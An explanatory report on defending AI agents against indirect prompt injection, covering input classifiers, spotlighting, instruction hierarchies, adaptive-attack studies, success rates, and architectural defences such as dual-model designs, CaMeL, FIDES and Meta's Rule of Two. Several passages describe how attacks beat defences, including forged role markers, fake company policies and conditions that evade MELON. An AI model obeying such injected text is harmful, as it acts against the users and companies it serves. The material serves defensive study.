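Since 2023, researchers and vendors have tried to make up for the labels and checks that front ends discard. Some add filters, markers or training to help the model recognise a hostile instruction. Others assume that the model will sometimes follow one, and use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do. Filters and training are easy to add to an existing product, but in 2025 one team got past all 12 defences it tested. Limits in code can rule out whole kinds of attack, but the agent completes fewer tasks and can still pass on false information.

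### Filters and marked text

An input classifier is a separate model that reads text before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an attack. Examples include Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor. A developer can put a classifier in front of any agent without changing the agent's model. But classifiers learn from known attacks, so they may miss an attack that doesn't resemble those. The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier with an email that read like normal office mail.

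Spotlighting changes the outside text itself to make its origin more obvious to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts markers at the start and end, marking inserts a character throughout, and encoding rewrites the whole text in another notation. A sentence from the supplier's price list could reach the model in any of these forms:

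```
Original:    Prices hold until May.
Delimiting:  <<Prices hold until May.>>
Marking:     Prices^hold^until^May.
Encoding:    UHJpY2VzIGhvbGQgdW50aWwgTWF5Lg==
```

The developer's instructions explain the format and tell the model to treat text in that format only as data. An attacker who guesses the delimiters can close them early and write the rest of the attack outside them. Marking and encoding are harder to escape because the program applies them to every word, but encoding only suits models that can decode text reliably. In the paper's tests, spotlighting made attacks significantly less successful across various tasks and models.

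Google's experiments raise doubts about why this works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. It seemed to work mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar pieces, which made the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction, rather than by labelling the text. It mostly preserved the quality of summaries, but Google expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

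### Ranking instructions by source

Developers have also trained models to give some sources more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes assigning privilege levels to instructions according to their source, as real operating systems do for programs, so that the model follows the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Marek's request for a summary would then outrank a conflicting instruction in the price list.

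The original method trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicts between three levels of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily during training. For example, a tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as a worse failure than a conflict between two sources near the bottom of the hierarchy.

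Ranking relies on correct labels, and mislabelled text has more power over a model that respects them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack called ChatInject, which forges role markers inside a tool's output to make the output look more privileged. The WordPress plugins that let visitors write system messages had the same problem, but their visitors could assign the role directly. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role partly by its style, so even correct labels aren't always enough.

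### Attackers who know the defence

Most developers of these defences tested them on fixed collections of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. A real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from companies that rely on such defences.

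One of the team's programs tries a set of attack texts on the protected system and scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal. It keeps the best, has a language model rewrite them, and repeats. Another program trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For agents, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications, where some of the data that the agent reads contains injections. The table shows how often the search program succeeded against defences aimed at prompt injection:

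| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to its source | More than 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | More than 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | More than 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
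| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign, but these rates measured how well the defences handled old attacks.

The successful texts often resembled routine office procedures. One presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the malicious action as part of that request. Another text cited a supposed company policy that required deleting a file whenever someone moved a meeting. A classifier that flagged such sentences would also flag many genuine workplace instructions.

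MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent calls the same tool in both runs, the instruction to call it probably came from the outside text. Attackers who knew this defeated MELON by adding a condition that made the model ignore the hostile instruction when it was summarising. The check that Nassi and colleagues proposed for Gemini should resist this trick, because one of its two plans never includes the outside text.

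People were even better at these attacks than the programs. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. The programs had large computing budgets, and the attack on the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score. Someone who emails a stranger's Copilot usually doesn't learn whether the attack worked. But many attackers could practise on their own account with the same product, as security researchers do. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. They caution against comparing success rates between defences, because the tests differed.

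### Injection results in 2026

Nasr and colleagues point out that training had produced real robustness in image recognition when it kept generating new attacks against the model instead of reusing a fixed collection. This method protects only against the kinds of attack that it generates. OpenAI has since tried something similar for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses and fix them before release. By 2026, OpenAI's latest models scored so high on commonly used robustness tests that those tests could no longer show much improvement.

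The results are much better than in the 2025 study, though the tests aren't the same. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in October. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, hundreds of times the direct rate. The indirect rate matters far more for an agent that reads other people's mail and files.

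Anthropic's results also improved, but its published comparisons are less specific. In its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, reports better resistance to indirect injection, but also that Mythos 5.1 was relatively prone to accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. The fake company policy in Nasr and colleagues' study was a claim of this kind.

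A low success rate still leaves a determined attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$,

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An attacker with 100 tries has about a 63% chance of getting past a filter that stops 99% of attempts. At GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate, the chance passes 50% on the 24th try and is about 95% after 100.

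Real attempts aren't independent. The same email sent 100 times may fail 100 times for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The formula matters less if the attacker has many targets, because an attack that works on 1% of mailboxes would compromise about 100 out of 10,000 whether or not the attempts are independent. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its tests, not the probability of a real breach, which also depends on the user's other protections.

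### A plan made before reading the file

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to build an assistant from two models without having to detect attacks. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

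Suppose Marek asks for a summary of his latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `EMAIL`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `EMAIL`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `SUMMARY`, which the privileged model then has the controller display. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but the privileged model receives only the two names, so the instruction can't make it send or delete anything.

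The quarantined model may return its answer directly if code can check that the answer is on a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". Any other answer must stay hidden, with only a name standing in for it. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it made assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text through. The design also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, which is false if someone persuades Marek to paste in a hostile prompt.

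The pattern protects the agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the rule that untrusted input, once the agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
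|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Pick an unwanted action from the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the text of an email that the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer | Get their own document misclassified |
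| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles outside text only by name | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes the answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The action selector works much as Alexa did, with a language model in place of sample sentences. It is very secure but, like Alexa, can only perform actions a developer anticipated. The map-reduce pattern suits jobs such as finding invoices among hundreds of files. An attacker could write a file that is wrongly classified as an invoice, but could achieve the same by submitting a fake invoice.

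Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example products, from a booking assistant to a software engineering agent. They doubt that any agent built to do arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees with current models. A company that wants such guarantees would therefore have to build several narrow agents instead of buying one general assistant.

### Labels that follow the data

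A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that moves through it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model looks up the address. But if an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there. Willison acknowledged this as a flaw in the two-model pattern.

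In DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The system attaches a label to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, explains that each label records where the value came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a labelled value inherits its restrictions. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or refuses it. Because Bob's address came from an untrusted file, the system can ask the user before sending the document.

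CaMeL's developers say it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark" and provides strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but they don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests could tire users here too. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, but worried about asking ordinary users to think about security policies.

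Later work has tried to check CaMeL's plans more thoroughly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor language for this. An error can send a Python program down a different path, and a value's type may be unknown until the program runs, so it is hard to prove in advance where data will go. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, and checks programs against such rules before they run. A rule might require an approval before every payment.

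FIDES, which Microsoft researchers developed at about the same time, uses similar labels with a more explicit way of combining them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let a label list the people who could have written a value and the people who may read it. If $W$ is the set of possible writers and $R$ the set of permitted readers, text that combines $x$ and $y$ gets

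$$W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

When two pieces of data are combined, anyone who could have influenced either one could have influenced the result, but only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if Marek, Priya and Ana may read one document, and Priya, Ana and Tom may read another, only Priya and Ana may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies two policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

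These policies soon block almost everything an ordinary agent does, because one email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted values with names, as in the two-model pattern, while still showing trusted fields to the model that makes the plan. If the plan depends on hidden text, FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict its answer, for example to yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request.

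A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let it influence the plan. But if the question is whether to pay an invoice, an attacker who controls the answer can still get the invoice paid.

### Sending Ana the figures

Suppose Priya has posted the supplier's latest price list in Slack, and Marek writes "@helper send Ana the figures from this file". Slack's signed record identifies Marek's account, the message and the file. Ordinary code looks up Ana's user ID and asks Marek which Ana he means if there are two. The planning model then writes something like this sketch, without seeing the file:

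```
file    = read_file("F2291")
figures = ask_quarantined("List the prices", file)
send_message(to="U_ANA", text=figures)
```

Marek chose the steps and the recipient, so the program labels both as trusted. The file is untrusted because its author is unknown, and only Marek, Priya and Ana may read it. The figures extracted from the file inherit its untrusted label and its list of permitted readers.

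Before sending the message, the policy checks that trusted sources determined the action and the recipient, and that Ana may read the figures. It doesn't require the text of the message to be trusted. If it did, Marek could never forward a supplier's prices. The message passes, and these are the results if something is wrong:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The file tells the agent to post the prices publicly | Blocked, because the planning model never reads the file and the quarantined model has no tools |
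| The file names a different recipient | No effect, because the recipient comes from Marek's request |
| Marek asks to send the figures to "the contact in the file" | Refused or held for Marek's approval, because the address is untrusted |
| Ana has no permission to read the file | Blocked, because she isn't a permitted reader |
| The file tells the quarantined model to add a phishing link | Gets through, unless another rule blocks links |
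| The file tells the quarantined model to change 8,400 to 4,800 | Gets through |

The false figure passes because the labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. Restricting the answer to numbers would remove a phishing link but would still let the false 4,800 through. If the price list were a spreadsheet, ordinary code could copy the cells without the model. Hidden instructions would then have no effect, though the supplier could still have entered the wrong price. The front end can also show Ana that an AI model extracted the figures from an outside file, and give her the file to check.

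Link previews effectively make the owner of the linked website another reader of the message, and a policy that counts only Ana as a reader would miss this. The policy in Costa and colleagues' tests let an agent that had read untrusted text send certain Slack messages, but only if they contained no web addresses.

The scheme assumes that Marek wrote the request. If another app posted it in his name, or an assistant ran it from a link he clicked, the labels are wrong from the start, and every later check relies on them. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it wouldn't stop the hostile descriptions that Trail of Bits presented to Claude Code.

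### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. A basic agent without policy checks allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed none with its policy checks on. With them off, it allowed 21, about as many as a simpler defence in which the model chose its tools at the start.

That zero excludes three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful, which the researchers ruled out after inspecting them. They excluded cases in which a policy had blocked or deliberately allowed the action, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. A false figure for Ana could fall into that last group.

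The labels in the test were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of future attacks and may wrongly trust a field such as a calendar title or file name. The result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but gives little indication of how often a real front end would label everything correctly.

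The protection came at a considerable cost to usefulness. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments. The paper emphasises that this is 8 percentage points more than the basic agent completed under policy checks. But it is 34 points less than the unprotected agent completed, which most companies would otherwise use.

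Some of the failures came from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made the conversation untrusted. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks rose to 16 points. Models have improved much since then, so more of these mistakes should disappear.

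A better model won't recover the tasks that the policies block on purpose. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is the same behavior that prompt injection exploits. For these tasks to run, either the user has to approve the actions or the company has to decide which files it trusts.

FIDES can also leak a little information, because it controls the data that the agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent messages a supplier only when the budget exceeds a certain amount, the supplier learns something about the budget from receiving the message. Preventing this completely would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues accept the leak as a reasonable compromise.

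### Strengthen the input or limit the agent

One argument for stronger input defences is that people want assistants that can handle requests no developer planned for. Marek may make such a request, and the right next step may depend on what an email says. A model that resists hostile text can handle this, while a fixed plan often can't. Attack success rates fell in 2026, which suggests that training helps, and an improved model helps every front end that uses it. Resistance in the model is also one of the few things that could protect the content of an answer, because a permission check won't detect that a hidden instruction changed 8,400 to 4,800.

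Critics of this approach say the security boundary shouldn't be at the input, because nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model. They prefer to assume that an attack will succeed and to limit what it can do. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* takes this view and describes tools such as nono, which has the operating system block an agent's access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. A hijacked model can't override those limits, but, as with terminal sandboxes, an attacker can still misuse whatever they allow.

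Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the blog mbgsec, welcomed the rule as a sign that hard boundaries were becoming popular, and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said prompt injection could be fixed.

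The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta to harms other than data theft. It covers UT Austin's fake delivery notice, for example, because the agent read untrusted mail, had access to a sensitive system and could change it.

Meta gives an example of restricting each property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it asks before booking and doesn't visit web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant can contact any website, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent can change a company's systems, so it reads only material from trusted authors. Marek's Slack bot would have to work without link previews and post its answers only in the thread it had read.

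An agent can also change its properties during a session. Meta describes one that first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. A hostile web page may still influence the agent's work on those files, but the agent can no longer send them anywhere. This suits an agent writing a research report better than an email assistant, which has to reply to people after reading their messages.

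Meta says that the rule doesn't replace other security measures or prevent less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. The rule also relies on human approval for agents that need all three properties. People often approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so removing a property is likely to protect users better than asking for their approval.

The rule doesn't make the perception layer unnecessary either. Even if that layer doesn't filter input, it still has to identify the speaker and label the sources. Meta's coding agent can avoid untrusted input only if something has recorded who wrote each document, and CaMeL and FIDES need the same information before they can apply a policy. A front end that discards authors' names therefore weakens both the rule and these two systems.

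Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as background agents, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. It is studying whether another AI model could supervise those agents. That would spare people constant prompts, but an attacker could also try to mislead the supervisor.
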